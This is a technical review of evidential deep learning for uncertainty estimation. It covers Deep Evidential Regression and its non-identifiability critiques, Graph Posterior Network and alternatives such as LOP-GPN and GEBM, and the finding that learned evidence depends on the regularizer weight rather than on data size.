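Amini and colleagues call 2ν + α the total evidence. Their regularizer penalizes evidence in proportion to the prediction error, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. They could not copy the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues, a divergence from the flat Dirichlet, because the divergence from a Normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. When they used a small positive amount instead, the results were extremely sensitive to its value.

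"Deep Evidential Regression" first tested the method on the curve y = x³ with added noise. The training inputs lay between −4 and 4, and the network's epistemic uncertainty grew outside that range. On nine small benchmark datasets, the paper reports that the method had the best negative log-likelihood, or one statistically tied with the best, and predicted about three to four times as fast as five dropout passes or an ensemble of five networks. Dropout had a lower error on some datasets, such as Energy, where its root mean squared error was 1.66 against 2.06 for the evidential network. The log-likelihood scores the predicted distribution of y as a whole, so it cannot test whether the method divides the variance correctly between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

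Amini and colleagues also trained a network on more than 27,000 indoor images to predict depth at every pixel. Its epistemic estimate had a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Uncertainty rose on photographs of outdoor driving scenes, although the training data contained none.

### One likelihood, many splits

In the Student-t formula, β and ν appear only in the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. Meinert and Lavin (2021) pointed out in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* that fitting a Student-t distribution, which has three parameters, therefore cannot determine the network's four outputs. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) developed this objection further in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* and investigated why the method seems to work anyway.

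The table shows four possible outputs, all with α = 2 and β(1 + ν)/ν = 2, and therefore a total variance of 2. The last two columns give the two parts of the loss for an observation one unit from γ, with λ = 0.01.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Negative log-likelihood | Regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1.54 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.04 |
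| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.54 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.54 | 2.00 |

With ν = 1 and β = 1, noise and lack of knowledge each contribute 1 to the variance. With ν = 9 and β = 1.8, noise contributes 1.8 and lack of knowledge 0.2. Both outputs define the same predictive distribution for y, so no dataset, however large, can favour one over the other. Meinert and Lavin compare the problem to observing only the sum of two independent Normal variables. We can estimate the sum of their variances from the observations, but not how much each variable contributes.

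The loss discards this information because it scores each observation separately. Under the model, two observations that shared one draw of μ and σ² would have a correlation of 1/(1 + ν), which is 0.5 for ν = 1 and 0.1 for ν = 9. Such pairs could therefore distinguish the two outputs, but the loss ignores the correlation even when a dataset contains repeated inputs.

### The regularizer decides

Only the regularizer differs between the rows of the table, and it is always lower when ν is smaller. Because it does not contain β, the network can reduce the total loss without changing the fit by lowering ν and β together. For any positive λ and any data that the network does not fit perfectly, the theoretical minimum is at ν → 0, where practically all the variance counts as epistemic. Meinert and Lavin add that this minimum is numerically unstable, so training does not converge to it in practice.

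They also argued that total evidence should instead be defined as ν + 2α, because ν imagined observations support the mean and 2α support the variance. But this sum also decreases as ν decreases and does not contain β, so the correction leaves the split undetermined.

Amini and colleagues had seen that the uncertainty estimates depend heavily on the regularizer's weight, λ. On the cubic curve, the uncertainty outside the training range decayed to zero as they reduced λ, and larger values inflated it. They chose 0.01 for this problem and 0.1 for depth estimation, and listed the need to tune λ as one of the method's main limitations. In their reply to the conference reviewers, they agreed that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on their experiments instead.

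### Why the method still works

Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 1,000 points, noise with a standard deviation of 3, and 50 separately initialized networks. They reproduced the high epistemic uncertainty outside the training range, but the estimated aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, less than a quarter of the true value, although the width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3. Within the training range, α was near 2. Together, these values imply that ν was about 0.03 and the epistemic standard deviation about 4.2, even though training data were plentiful there.

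One explanation for the variation in ν is that the network learns some parts of the input range faster than others. The regularizer pushes ν down with a force of 2λ|y − γ|, so ν falls fastest where the prediction error is large. The errors in the first few passes through the data largely determine how small ν becomes. The epistemic estimate therefore mainly reflects how slowly the network learned each region. Outside the training range there are no errors to push ν down, so the high uncertainty there depends on how the network extrapolates.

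Something must also keep ν from falling too far. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar regularizer to a likelihood that did not contain ν, training drove ν to practically zero and the estimate became useless. In evidential regression, the width of the Student-t distribution depends on ν. While errors are large, the likelihood widens the distribution, which also lowers ν. Once the errors shrink, the likelihood narrows the distribution again and limits any further fall in ν. After the width reaches the right value, ν and β can decrease together without affecting the fit, but by then the errors are small and the decrease is slow.

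Meinert and colleagues found a similar result in depth estimation. When they reran the published code, the epistemic estimate was nearly the same as the width of the Student-t distribution, which mainly reflects noise in the data. They also trained an ordinary network that outputs only a mean and a variance, and used its standard deviation as the epistemic score. Between 26,000 and 45,000 training iterations, this score became less well calibrated but better at separating indoor scenes from outdoor driving. They suspect that the predicted width is much larger than the noise where the model fits badly, which makes it a usable epistemic score as long as the true noise is small.

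They conclude that evidential regression is a heuristic whose relative values can be informative but whose absolute values have no standard statistical meaning. They consider it valuable for systems that pass their most uncertain cases to a person, which need only a good ranking. A scientist who wants to know how much of an error more data would remove needs the actual split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

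### Repairs

Meinert and colleagues proposed new definitions of both uncertainties. They use the width of the Student-t distribution, √(β(1 + ν)/(να)), as the aleatoric standard deviation, and 1/√ν as the epistemic score. In the table above, the width is 1 in every row, so the noise estimate no longer depends on the arbitrary choice of ν. The epistemic score still does, ranging from 10 in the first row to 0.1 in the last. On the depth task, this score was also less helpful than the original epistemic estimate.

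Meinert and colleagues also changed the regularizer so that it divides the prediction error by the predicted width. Otherwise, noisy regions produce large errors and therefore a low ν, even where there is plenty of data. They tested this on 1,000 generated points with a narrow spike in the middle and noise ten times as large on the right of it as on the left. The network could not fit the spike, so epistemic uncertainty should have risen there equally on both sides. The original regularizer gave a lopsided estimate. The scaled error gave a symmetric one, although the results varied between training runs. Amini and colleagues had similarly replaced the absolute error with a standardized one when they tested whether the method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Scaling the error changes how training sets ν, but the likelihood still does not constrain ν, and Meinert and colleagues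 acknowledge that they "cannot fundamentally fix the underlying issue".

Other repairs address accuracy. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, found that evidential regression had noticeably larger errors than standard regression on several benchmark datasets. They trace this to the gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the prediction,

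∂L/∂γ = −(2α + 1)(y − γ)ν / ((y − γ)²ν + 2β(1 + ν)),

which tends to zero as ν does, so the network stops correcting γ. (The published formula omits the ν after the squared error, but the limit is the same.) This is the regression counterpart of the zero-evidence problem in classifiers. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) describes a similar "High Uncertainty Area" where gradients vanish, and also adds a regularizer to counter it.

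The vanishing gradient and the undetermined split are related but different problems. For an observation one unit from γ, the gradient is −1 in every row of the table, including the row with ν = 0.01, because β shrinks along with ν. If β stays at 1 while ν falls to 0.01, the gradient is only −0.025. The network therefore stops learning when the predicted distribution becomes very wide, and a small ν does not cause this as long as β is small too.

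Wu and colleagues add the squared error divided by the total predicted variance,

(y − γ)² · ν(α − 1)/(β(1 + ν)),

and treat the second factor as a constant, so the term changes only γ. They report lower errors on real datasets with little loss in the quality of the uncertainty estimates. According to the formula, the term helps most with large errors at moderate evidence. With ν = 1, β = 1, α = 2 and an error of 10, its gradient is −10, against −0.48 for the likelihood. But the second factor also tends to zero with ν when β is fixed. With ν = 0.01 and an error of 1, the extra gradient is about −0.02, roughly the same as the likelihood's own, so the term does not prevent learning from stalling in that limit. It also has no direct effect on ν or β, and so leaves the split undetermined.

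Meinert and Lavin had proposed removing the free parameter by setting 2α = rν, where r is the same for every input, and dropping the regularizer. The network then outputs only three numbers, which the likelihood can determine in principle. But the choice of r now determines the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In the example with α = 2, r = 4 gives ν = 1 and equal shares, while r = 4/9 gives ν = 9 and shares of 1.8 and 0.2. Meinert and Lavin accept that the method no longer determines the overall scale of the uncertainties, so a user would have to calibrate that scale separately.

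The amount of evidence then depends entirely on α, and the likelihood can estimate α only from the tails of the distribution. Few observations fall in the tails, and Meinert and Lavin found that fits to small samples were biased. For example, the noise in the cubic experiment was exactly Normal, which corresponds to an infinite α, but the likelihood and the regularizer together led the networks to settle near 2.

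They tested the coupled version on a problem with two targets, using the multivariate form of the Normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which also predicts the correlation between the targets. They drew 300 noisy points around a circle, with the fewest on one side, and trained 100 small networks with r = 1. On average, the evidence dropped where the data were sparse, as intended, but some networks did not show this. With fewer points the networks overfitted badly, and with more points the evidence was high everywhere. In 2025, *PRESCRIBE* still counted only one study of multivariate evidential regression, although the survey by Ulmer and colleagues also lists a version of Prior Networks for regression with a Normal-Wishart distribution, a close relative.

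Natural Posterior Network uses the same coupling with r = 1 but takes the evidence from its latent density instead of the tails of the noise.

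## Graph Posterior Network: passing evidence between connected nodes

Posterior Network and Natural Posterior Network treat each input independently. In a graph, the inputs are nodes connected by edges, and linked nodes often have related labels. CoraML, a common test dataset, contains 2,995 scientific papers. Each paper is a node, the words of its abstract are its features, its research topic is its class, and citations are the edges. About 79% of the edges join papers on the same topic, a tendency called homophily. When an abstract is uninformative, a classifier can therefore infer the topic from the linked papers.

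The usual task is node classification, in which a model is given the whole graph but only a few labels and predicts the rest. Graph neural networks do this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Neighbours should also affect how certain a prediction is. *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) proposes rules for how they should do so and a model that satisfies those rules.

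### Three axioms for uncertainty on a graph

An earlier method, from *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), took its evidence from the labels alone. It counted every labelled node as evidence for its class, weighted by its distance from the node being classified. In the version that Stadler and colleagues used as a baseline, a labelled node d steps away contributes exp(−d²/2)/√(2π), which is 0.24 for a direct neighbour, 0.05 at two steps and 0.004 at three. A node with two labelled class-one neighbours and one labelled class-two node two steps away gets Dir(1.48, 1.05).

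Zhao and colleagues trained a graph neural network to stay close to this estimate. The estimate ignores features, so in a citation graph, a paper with a garbled abstract gets as much evidence as a normal one in the same position. Stadler and colleagues add that the full network, which also uses dropout and a second "teacher" network, cannot easily distinguish uncertainty about a node's features from uncertainty about its surroundings.

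They state three axioms for homophilic graphs:

1. Without neighbours, a node's prediction depends only on its own features, and its uncertainty is higher the more these differ from the training features.
2. If a node's own features make it epistemically more certain, its neighbours become more certain too.
3. A node's aleatoric uncertainty is higher if its neighbours are ambiguous or contradict each other.

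The axioms are deliberately informal, so to prove results about them, Stadler and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the mean class probabilities and epistemic uncertainty by the total evidence.

### Diffusing the pseudo-counts

Graph Posterior Network (GPN) first ignores the edges and computes pseudo-counts from each node's own features, as Posterior Network does. The second step spreads the pseudo-counts over the graph:

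β_c^agg(v) = Σ_u Π(v,u) · β_c^own(u),

where β_c^own(u) is the pseudo-count of class c from node u's own features. The weight Π(v,u) measures how important node u is to node v. The third step is the usual Bayesian update, α_c = 1 + β_c^agg(v).

The weights come from personalized PageRank. Imagine a walker who starts at node v. At every step the walker returns to v with a fixed teleport probability ε, and otherwise follows a random edge. Π(v,u) is the share of time that the walker spends at u in the long run. Nearby nodes get high weights, and the teleport keeps the walker from losing touch with the starting point. A computer can approximate the result without simulating walks. As *Transforming PageRank into an Infinite-Depth Graph Neural Network* (2022) describes it, the model repeats the update

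H^(l+1) = (1 − ε) · Â · H^(l) + ε · H^(0),

where H^(0) holds the starting values of all nodes and Â is the matrix of edges, rescaled by the number of edges at each node. GPN uses ten repetitions. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, had introduced this scheme to spread class predictions. GPN spreads pseudo-counts instead, so a node with little evidence also has little influence.

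Suppose two nodes link only to each other and ε is 0.2. Each node then gives itself a weight of 0.56 and the other 0.44. If one starts with 40 pseudo-counts and the other with none, the first ends with 22 and the second with 18. Because the weights sum to one, diffusion averages evidence instead of adding it up. A node with 40 pseudo-counts still has 40 after diffusion, whether it has one neighbour with 40 or fifty neighbours with 40 each.

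*Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) reports that the Graph Posterior Network experiments instead used a symmetric normalization, which divides the weight of an edge by the square root of the product of the two nodes' edge counts. The weights then no longer sum to one. In a single step, a node with 16 neighbours that have 4 edges each receives twice their average evidence, while a node with 4 neighbours that have 16 edges each receives half. Well-connected nodes therefore look more certain for reasons unrelated to their features.

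Training first fits only the flows for five passes, then fits all the model's parts together with Posterior Network's loss. The model also uses one of Natural Posterior Network's scaled certainty budgets, which is about 620 million on OGBN Arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers.

### The three theorems

Stadler and colleagues prove one theorem per axiom. They assume an encoder with ReLU units, diffusion by personalized PageRank and a latent density with bounded derivatives.

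Theorem 1 carries over the far-from-data result of Natural Posterior Network, with the same conditions, to a node without neighbours.

By Theorem 2, a node's total evidence rises when the evidence from a neighbour's own features rises. This follows from the diffusion formula, because the total evidence after diffusion is a weighted average of the totals before it.

The first part of Theorem 3 shows that ambiguous neighbours make a node ambiguous. After diffusion, a node's class probabilities are an average of the other nodes' class probabilities, weighted by Π(v,u) and by each node's evidence. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of this average is at least the average of the individual entropies. The second part concerns conflict, and shows that a node's entropy rises if a neighbour's probability shifts from the node's winning class to another class. The proof assumes that the winning class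 stays ahead and the neighbour's evidence stays fixed.

The theorems show that the model behaves as the axioms demand. Whether conflict between neighbours really belongs to aleatoric uncertainty is a separate question.

### When neighbours disagree

Consider a node with two classes whose own features provide no evidence. Its weight on itself is 0.2. It has a weight of 0.5 on a neighbour with pseudo-counts (40, 0) and 0.3 on a neighbour with (0, 40). Diffusion gives

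0.2 · (0, 0) + 0.5 · (40, 0) + 0.3 · (0, 40) = (20, 12),

and the prediction is Dir(21,13). The mean probability of class one is 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If both neighbours had supported class one, the result would have been Dir(33,1), with the same total evidence of 34. The disagreement leaves the epistemic score unchanged, and the model reports well-established odds of roughly 62 to 38. Neither neighbour supports such odds, since one points almost certainly to class one and the other almost certainly to class two.

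Stadler and colleagues consider this appropriate because they regard conflicting information from the neighbourhood as irreducible. Damke and Hüllermeier reply that this depends on how the graph grows. In a molecule or a grid of pixels, a node's neighbourhood stays the same size as more data arrives, so the conflict cannot be resolved. In citation and social networks, nodes keep gaining neighbours. Under the Barabási-Albert model, a standard account of such growth, a node's expected number of edges grows with the square root of the graph's size, so it increases tenfold when the graph grows 100-fold. With homophily, most of the new neighbours will resemble the node and outweigh the misleading one. The conflict is then reducible, and the model should report it as epistemic uncertainty.

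Their alternative, LOP-GPN, uses linear opinion pooling, a method from decision analysis for combining the judgements of several experts. It keeps the Dirichlet distributions of the individual nodes and mixes them:

0.2 · Dir(1,1) + 0.5 · Dir(41,1) + 0.3 · Dir(1,41).

The mixture has a peak at each end of the scale. The table compares it with GPN's output for the same node, using natural logarithms.

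| Quantity | GPN | LOP-GPN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of class one | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Entropy of the mean (total) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The two models' label predictions are equally uncertain, but the models assign that uncertainty to almost opposite causes. In LOP-GPN, the aleatoric uncertainty is always the weighted average of the nodes' aleatoric uncertainties, so conflict between nodes cannot increase it.

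In a second paper, *CUQ-GNN* (2024), Damke and Hüllermeier show that GPN also pools opinions, but by log-linear pooling, which multiplies the densities after raising each to the power of its weight. In the example, the product is proportional to p^20 · (1 − p)^12, so the pooled opinion is Dir(21,13). An advantage of this rule is external Bayesianity, which means that updating the pooled opinion on new evidence gives the same result as updating each opinion before pooling. The choice of rule depends on what a neighbour's evidence represents. Multiplying suits nodes that share one set of class probabilities, while mixing suits a node that resembles one of its neighbours when we don't know which one.

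One problem with the mixture is that an uninformed node with Dir(1,1) has a mutual information of 0.19, less than the 0.49 of the node with two well-informed but conflicting neighbours. Damke and Hüllermeier suspect that this ranking explains why LOP-GPN's accuracy dropped on three datasets when they kept only the nodes with the lowest mutual information. With other uncertainty scores, LOP-GPN matched or beat GPN in nearly all of these tests.

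LOP-GPN also needs the individual weights, which take a lot of memory to store for a large graph, so it discards the smallest ones. The formula that Damke and Hüllermeier print for the weights, (εI + (1 − ε)Â)^L, describes a walker who sometimes stands still but never jumps back to the start. After many steps, these weights would no longer depend on the starting node, whereas those of personalized PageRank still would.

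Hofman and colleagues compared the two models on a small synthetic graph. LOP-GPN's epistemic uncertainty was high near the boundaries between clusters, where all of its misclassified nodes lay. GPN's epistemic uncertainty was more evenly spread and was high for most of one cluster.

### Unknown classes and corrupted features

Stadler and colleagues compared GPN with 13 baselines on eight graphs: five citation or co-author networks, two Amazon graphs of products that customers buy together, and OGBN Arxiv. On every graph except OGBN Arxiv, they used 5% of the nodes for training and averaged the results of 100 runs.

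In the first test they removed several classes from the training labels but left the nodes in the graph. On CoraML, this affected three of seven classes and 45% of the nodes. In the other tests they replaced the features of single nodes with random values, either zeros and ones with equal probability (Bernoulli noise) or draws from a Normal distribution. The table gives the AUC-ROC for telling these nodes from normal ones, using GPN's total evidence with and without diffusion. It also gives the best result among the five baselines in the paper's main table, taking the better score for each baseline.

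| Test | Dataset | GPN, with network effects | GPN, own features only | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out classes | CoraML | 86.3 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| Left-out classes | Amazon Photos | 92.0 | 76.6 | 88.5 |
| Left-out classes | OGBN Arxiv | 74.8 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| Bernoulli noise | CoraML | 55.2 | 89.5 | 66.3 |
| Bernoulli noise | Amazon Photos | 60.5 | 75.2 | 59.1 |
| Bernoulli noise | OGBN Arxiv | 55.8 | 93.1 | 51.3 |
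| Normal noise | CoraML | 56.5 | 100.0 | 71.1 |
| Normal noise | Amazon Photos | 61.9 | 100.0 | 69.0 |
| Normal noise | OGBN Arxiv | 55.9 | 95.5 | 66.4 |

Diffusion helps to detect unknown classes because their nodes tend to link to each other, so their evidence counts stay low after averaging. The same averaging hides a single corrupted node, which receives evidence from its healthy neighbours. Stadler and colleagues expected this, since high certainty is justified when the model can recover the right class from the neighbours. But a user must know in advance which kind of anomaly to look for, because neither the score before diffusion nor the score after it works for both.

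The noise tests are also easier than they sound. Stadler and colleagues describe Bernoulli noise as a small perturbation because the features remain zeros and ones. But a CoraML abstract contains about 50 of the 2,879 words in the vocabulary, and a noisy one contains about 1,440, so counting words would detect the noise. The difference is smaller on Amazon Photos, where an average product has 259 of 745 possible words and a noisy one has about 373, and GPN's score is also lower there.

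More usefully, GPN was 81.5% accurate on CoraML nodes with Normal noise, while the best baseline in the main table reached 21.0%. GPN assigns almost no evidence to a node with extreme features, so the node's neighbours determine the prediction. When Stadler and colleagues perturbed 80% of all nodes, GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5%, while the baselines lost more than 50% once a fifth of the nodes were noisy. GPN's average evidence fell as more nodes were perturbed, whereas the baselines became more certain.

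Damke and Hüllermeier could not reproduce GPN's robustness to noise. Starting from the published code, with the same splits and hyperparameters, they measured an accuracy of only 17.9% for GPN on CoraML under Normal noise, compared with 81.7% for LOP-GPN. GPN's accuracies were identical with symmetric and random-walk normalization on all six datasets. This would happen if both versions assigned every node to the same class, which suggests a numerical failure rather than a weakness of the method. Damke and Hüllermeier do not discuss the discrepancy. A later comparison from Munich, where GPN originated, again found GPN's accuracy robust to such noise.

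In the re-run, GPN with symmetric normalization detected left-out classes better than LOP-GPN on all six datasets when mutual information was the score, by 86.2 to 45.2 on CoraML. Damke and Hüllermeier's argument about growing neighbourhoods may be right, but their epistemic score may still be worse at this task because a new class whose members link to each other produces little conflict. LOP-GPN classified the known classes better on both Amazon graphs, with 94.0% against 91.5% on Amazon Photos.

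Stadler and colleagues also rewired edges at random. GPN's aleatoric uncertainty rose, but its average epistemic uncertainty did not change. They call this reasonable because the average evidence in a node's neighbourhood stays the same. This also means that GPN's evidence cannot be used to detect that the links have become unreliable.

### Energy at several scales

Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) tested this weakness in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*. They trained on nodes whose neighbours mostly share their class and treated the nodes with the least similar neighbours as out-of-distribution. GPN's epistemic score had an AUC-ROC of 51.5 on CoraML, 47.0 on Amazon Photos and 45.5 on a co-author network, about the same as guessing. Its aleatoric score did better, at 61 to 67, as the third axiom would suggest.

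Their own model, GEBM, aims to produce one score that responds to every kind of anomaly. It works on an ordinary, already trained network and starts from the energy, −ln Σ_y exp(o_y), where o_y is the network's output for class y before the softmax. Large outputs give a low energy, which GEBM interprets as familiarity. The model computes the energy at three scales:

- The independent energy uses only the node's own features.
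- The group energy first computes each node's energy and then averages it over the graph.
- The local energy first averages the outputs for each class over the graph and then computes the energy.

Suppose a node gives equal weight to two neighbours with outputs (5, −5) and (−5, 5). Each neighbour has an energy of −5.0, so the group energy is also −5.0 and the node looks familiar. The local energy, computed after averaging the outputs to (0, 0), is −0.69, which is higher because the neighbours conflict. GEBM combines the three energies with a soft maximum, so one high energy is enough to raise the score. It also adds a Gaussian term to counter the growth of a ReLU network's outputs far from the data. This term gives the implied density a finite integral and lets the energies serve as pseudo-counts in GPN's formula. With these pseudo-counts, GEBM kept its accuracy as more nodes received Normal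 noise, as GPN did.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues also removed the OOD nodes from the graph during training, whereas Stadler and colleagues left them in, which exposes the model to their features and edges. With the OOD nodes removed, GPN still detected left-out classes well, scoring 88.1 on CoraML (GEBM scored 91.6) and 87.3 on Amazon Photos (GEBM scored 83.6). Over seven kinds of anomaly, GEBM's average rank among 11 epistemic scores was between 2.5 and 3.8, depending on the dataset, and GPN's was between 5.3 and 7.2. On noisy features, GPN scored between 52 and 60, similar to its results with diffusion but far below the near-perfect results that Stadler and colleagues obtained from the node's own features. GEBM did poorly on nodes with few connections, where several rivals succeeded. Fuchsgruber and colleagues attribute the rivals' success to symmetric normalization, which gives well-connected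 nodes higher values regardless of signal quality.

### Evidence from pretrained graph networks

Retraining a large graph network only to obtain uncertainties is wasteful. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, leave the trained classifier unchanged and attach a small two-layer network to its hidden features. This probe predicts a single number, the evidence e, and the Dirichlet parameters for C classes are

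α = (C + e) · p,

where p is the classifier's softmax output. Uncertain cross-entropy alone cannot train such a probe. Since p is fixed, the loss falls whenever e rises, for every labelled node and whatever its label, and the probe learns to give high evidence to familiar and unfamiliar nodes alike.

Yu and colleagues therefore add two regularizers. One ties the probe's hidden layer to the class-wise evidence. The other uses the classifier's confidence r, its largest class probability, as a stand-in for the probability that a node is in-distribution:

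max(0, 100 − e)² + (1 − r)/r · max(0, e)².

For a fixed r, this term is smallest at e = 100r. A node with a confidence of 0.9 should therefore get 90 units of evidence, while a tie between two classes should get only 50, even if it is well documented. The second regularizer thus makes evidence a rescaled copy of softmax confidence, which cannot distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Yu and colleagues report the best average performance at detecting OOD and misclassified nodes, and a top-two rank in 60 of 150 OOD tests. Those results show that the method ranks nodes usefully, but there is little reason in the training signal to interpret e as an amount of knowledge.

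The network in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (2025) keeps more of the graph's structure. It computes separate evidence for each distance from a node, converts each set into belief masses and vacuity, and fuses the resulting opinions, taking their uncertainty into account.

### Growing the graph

Damke and Hüllermeier's objection is about what would happen with more data, which cannot be determined from OOD tests on a fixed graph. In *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) train a model on a series of graphs, each containing the last, and check whether its average epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

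A larger graph gives more information about the same random process only if that process is projective, meaning that a small graph has the same distribution as the corresponding part of a larger one. Dense graphons, which link each pair of nodes with a probability that depends on hidden properties of the two, are projective, and Meneghini and colleagues used them for their experiments. Many models of sparse networks are not projective, so the argument from growing neighbourhoods needs care when applied to them.

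GPN and its relatives failed the test because their uncertainty did not shrink enough and still depended on the models' settings. Meneghini and colleagues attribute this to the loss, in which the entropy weight λ, rather than the size of the graph, determines the amount of evidence, as in Posterior Network. GPN's published settings use a λ of 0.00001 for the Amazon graphs and 0.001 for the others. Meneghini and colleagues propose ensembles whose members train on resampled versions of the graph. The uncertainty of these ensembles fell more than that of ordinary ensembles as the graph grew, but Meneghini and colleagues call them only "candidate" consistent predictors. The ensembles also need several forward passes instead of one.

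The same paper compares nine graph evidential models on PubMed, a citation graph of medical papers. On left-out classes, GPN's epistemic uncertainty scored 0.769, an extension that also regularizes the distances between nodes scored 0.857, and LOP-GPN scored 0.651. With Normal noise, the best version of *CUQ-GNN*, which uses a graph network as its encoder, scored 0.994, while GPN scored 0.642. The network of Zhao and colleagues scored 1.000 with Normal noise and 0.288 with Bernoulli noise. No model was best at everything, and on left-out classes aleatoric or total uncertainty often scored higher than epistemic uncertainty.

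### Graphs whose linked nodes differ

All these diffusion methods rely on homophily, which Stadler and colleagues name as a limitation of GPN. In a graph of trades, for example, buyers link to sellers, so a buyer with an unremarkable profile and several clearly recognizable sellers as neighbours would receive strong evidence for being a seller. Diffusion would then produce a wrong prediction with low uncertainty.

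Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, studied such graphs, which researchers call heterophilic. In an ordinary network, each layer processes only the output of the previous one, so information about the label can be lost but never regained. Each layer of a graph network also brings in nodes one step farther away. Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that the information in a node's representation changes between layers by the gain from these new nodes minus the loss through processing, which neighbours can partly restore. If the new nodes resemble the original one, the gain shrinks with depth. In a heterophilic graph they differ, and each layer's representation may contain information that the others lack.

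The last layer alone is then a poor basis for estimating density. Fuchsgruber and colleagues join the representations from all layers and estimate the density from the distances to the nearest training nodes, without diffusion and without retraining the classifier. They report that this method gave the best epistemic uncertainty estimates on heterophilic graphs and matched other estimators that work with any trained network on homophilic ones. It can replace GPN's epistemic score but not its evidential predictions, because it does not output a Dirichlet distribution.

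## Why the learned evidence does not depend on the amount of data

The dependence on the entropy weight λ that Meneghini and colleagues found in Graph Posterior Network also occurs in models that don't use graphs. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) derived the Dirichlet distribution that minimizes the loss at each input. Its total evidence depends only on λ and the number of classes, not on the number of training examples.

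### One divergence behind three losses

Reverse-KL Prior Networks, belief matching and Posterior Network have different motivations. Malinin and Gales chose target distributions by hand. Joo, Chung and Seo derived belief matching in 2020 from variational inference, and Charpentier and colleagues justified uncertain cross-entropy with a general framework for updating beliefs. Shen and colleagues prove that, with a flat prior, all three methods minimize the same quantity on the training data:

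E KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1 + ν·1_y)].

Here 1_y is a vector with 1 in the position of label y and 0 elsewhere, and ν is the number of pseudo-observations that the loss attaches to each label. Prior Networks add a second term for OOD inputs.

To see the equivalence for uncertain cross-entropy, set ν = 1/λ. The log-density of the target is then (1/λ) · ln p_y plus a constant, so

λ · KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1 + 1_y/λ)] = E[−ln p_y] − λ · H(Dir(α)) + constant.

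The right-hand side is Posterior Network's loss, which differs from the belief matching loss only by a constant. A Prior Network whose in-distribution target is Dir(101,1,1) therefore has the same loss on its training data as a Posterior Network with λ = 0.01.

### The distribution that minimizes the loss

Let η(x) be the true class distribution at input x. Averaged over the labels that x can carry, the loss is

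Σ_c η_c · E[−ln p_c] − λ · H(Dir(α)).

The first term is −λ times the expected log of the product of all p_c^(η_c/λ). Up to a constant factor, that product is the density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + η_c/λ. The average loss is therefore

λ · KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1 + η(x)/λ)] + constant,

and an unrestricted model minimizes it by outputting

α(x) = 1 + η(x)/λ, with total evidence K + 1/λ.

More data helps the network to estimate η(x), but it does not change the total.

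For example, a coin has two classes, so the Dirichlet is a Beta distribution and the flat prior is Beta(1,1). The table compares the Bayesian posterior with the minimizer of the loss for λ = 1, using the observed frequencies in place of η.

| Data | Bayesian posterior | Mean and standard deviation | Minimizer of the loss | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | Beta(8,4) | 0.67 ± 0.13 | Beta(1.7,1.3) | 0.57 ± 0.25 |
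| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | Beta(701,301) | 0.70 ± 0.014 | Beta(1.7,1.3) | 0.57 ± 0.25 |

The Bayesian objective adds the log-likelihoods of all N tosses and counts the prior once. The evidential loss averages over the tosses, which in effect counts the prior once per toss. Setting λ = 1/N corrects this. For the ten tosses, λ = 0.1 gives Beta(8,4), and for the thousand, λ = 0.001 gives Beta(701,301). This works because every toss concerns the same unknown probability. In a classifier, crowded regions of the input space have more relevant observations than sparse ones, but λ is the same everywhere.

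Posterior Network's experiments used λ = 10⁻⁵. With ten classes, the minimizer has a total evidence of 100,010 for every training input, regardless of the number of training images. That is about twice the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set. For an image that is equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes, the minimizer assigns Dir(10001,…,10001), which gives each class a mean probability of 10% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

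Without the entropy term (λ = 0), the minimizer is a spike at η(x), and epistemic uncertainty disappears. Bengs and colleagues showed this in 2022 and argued that other values of λ fail too. Shen and colleagues found that two of the three proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of a spike to be 0, when it is −∞. They conclude that the claim about small positive λ no longer holds once this is corrected, while the claim about large λ holds for every positive λ.

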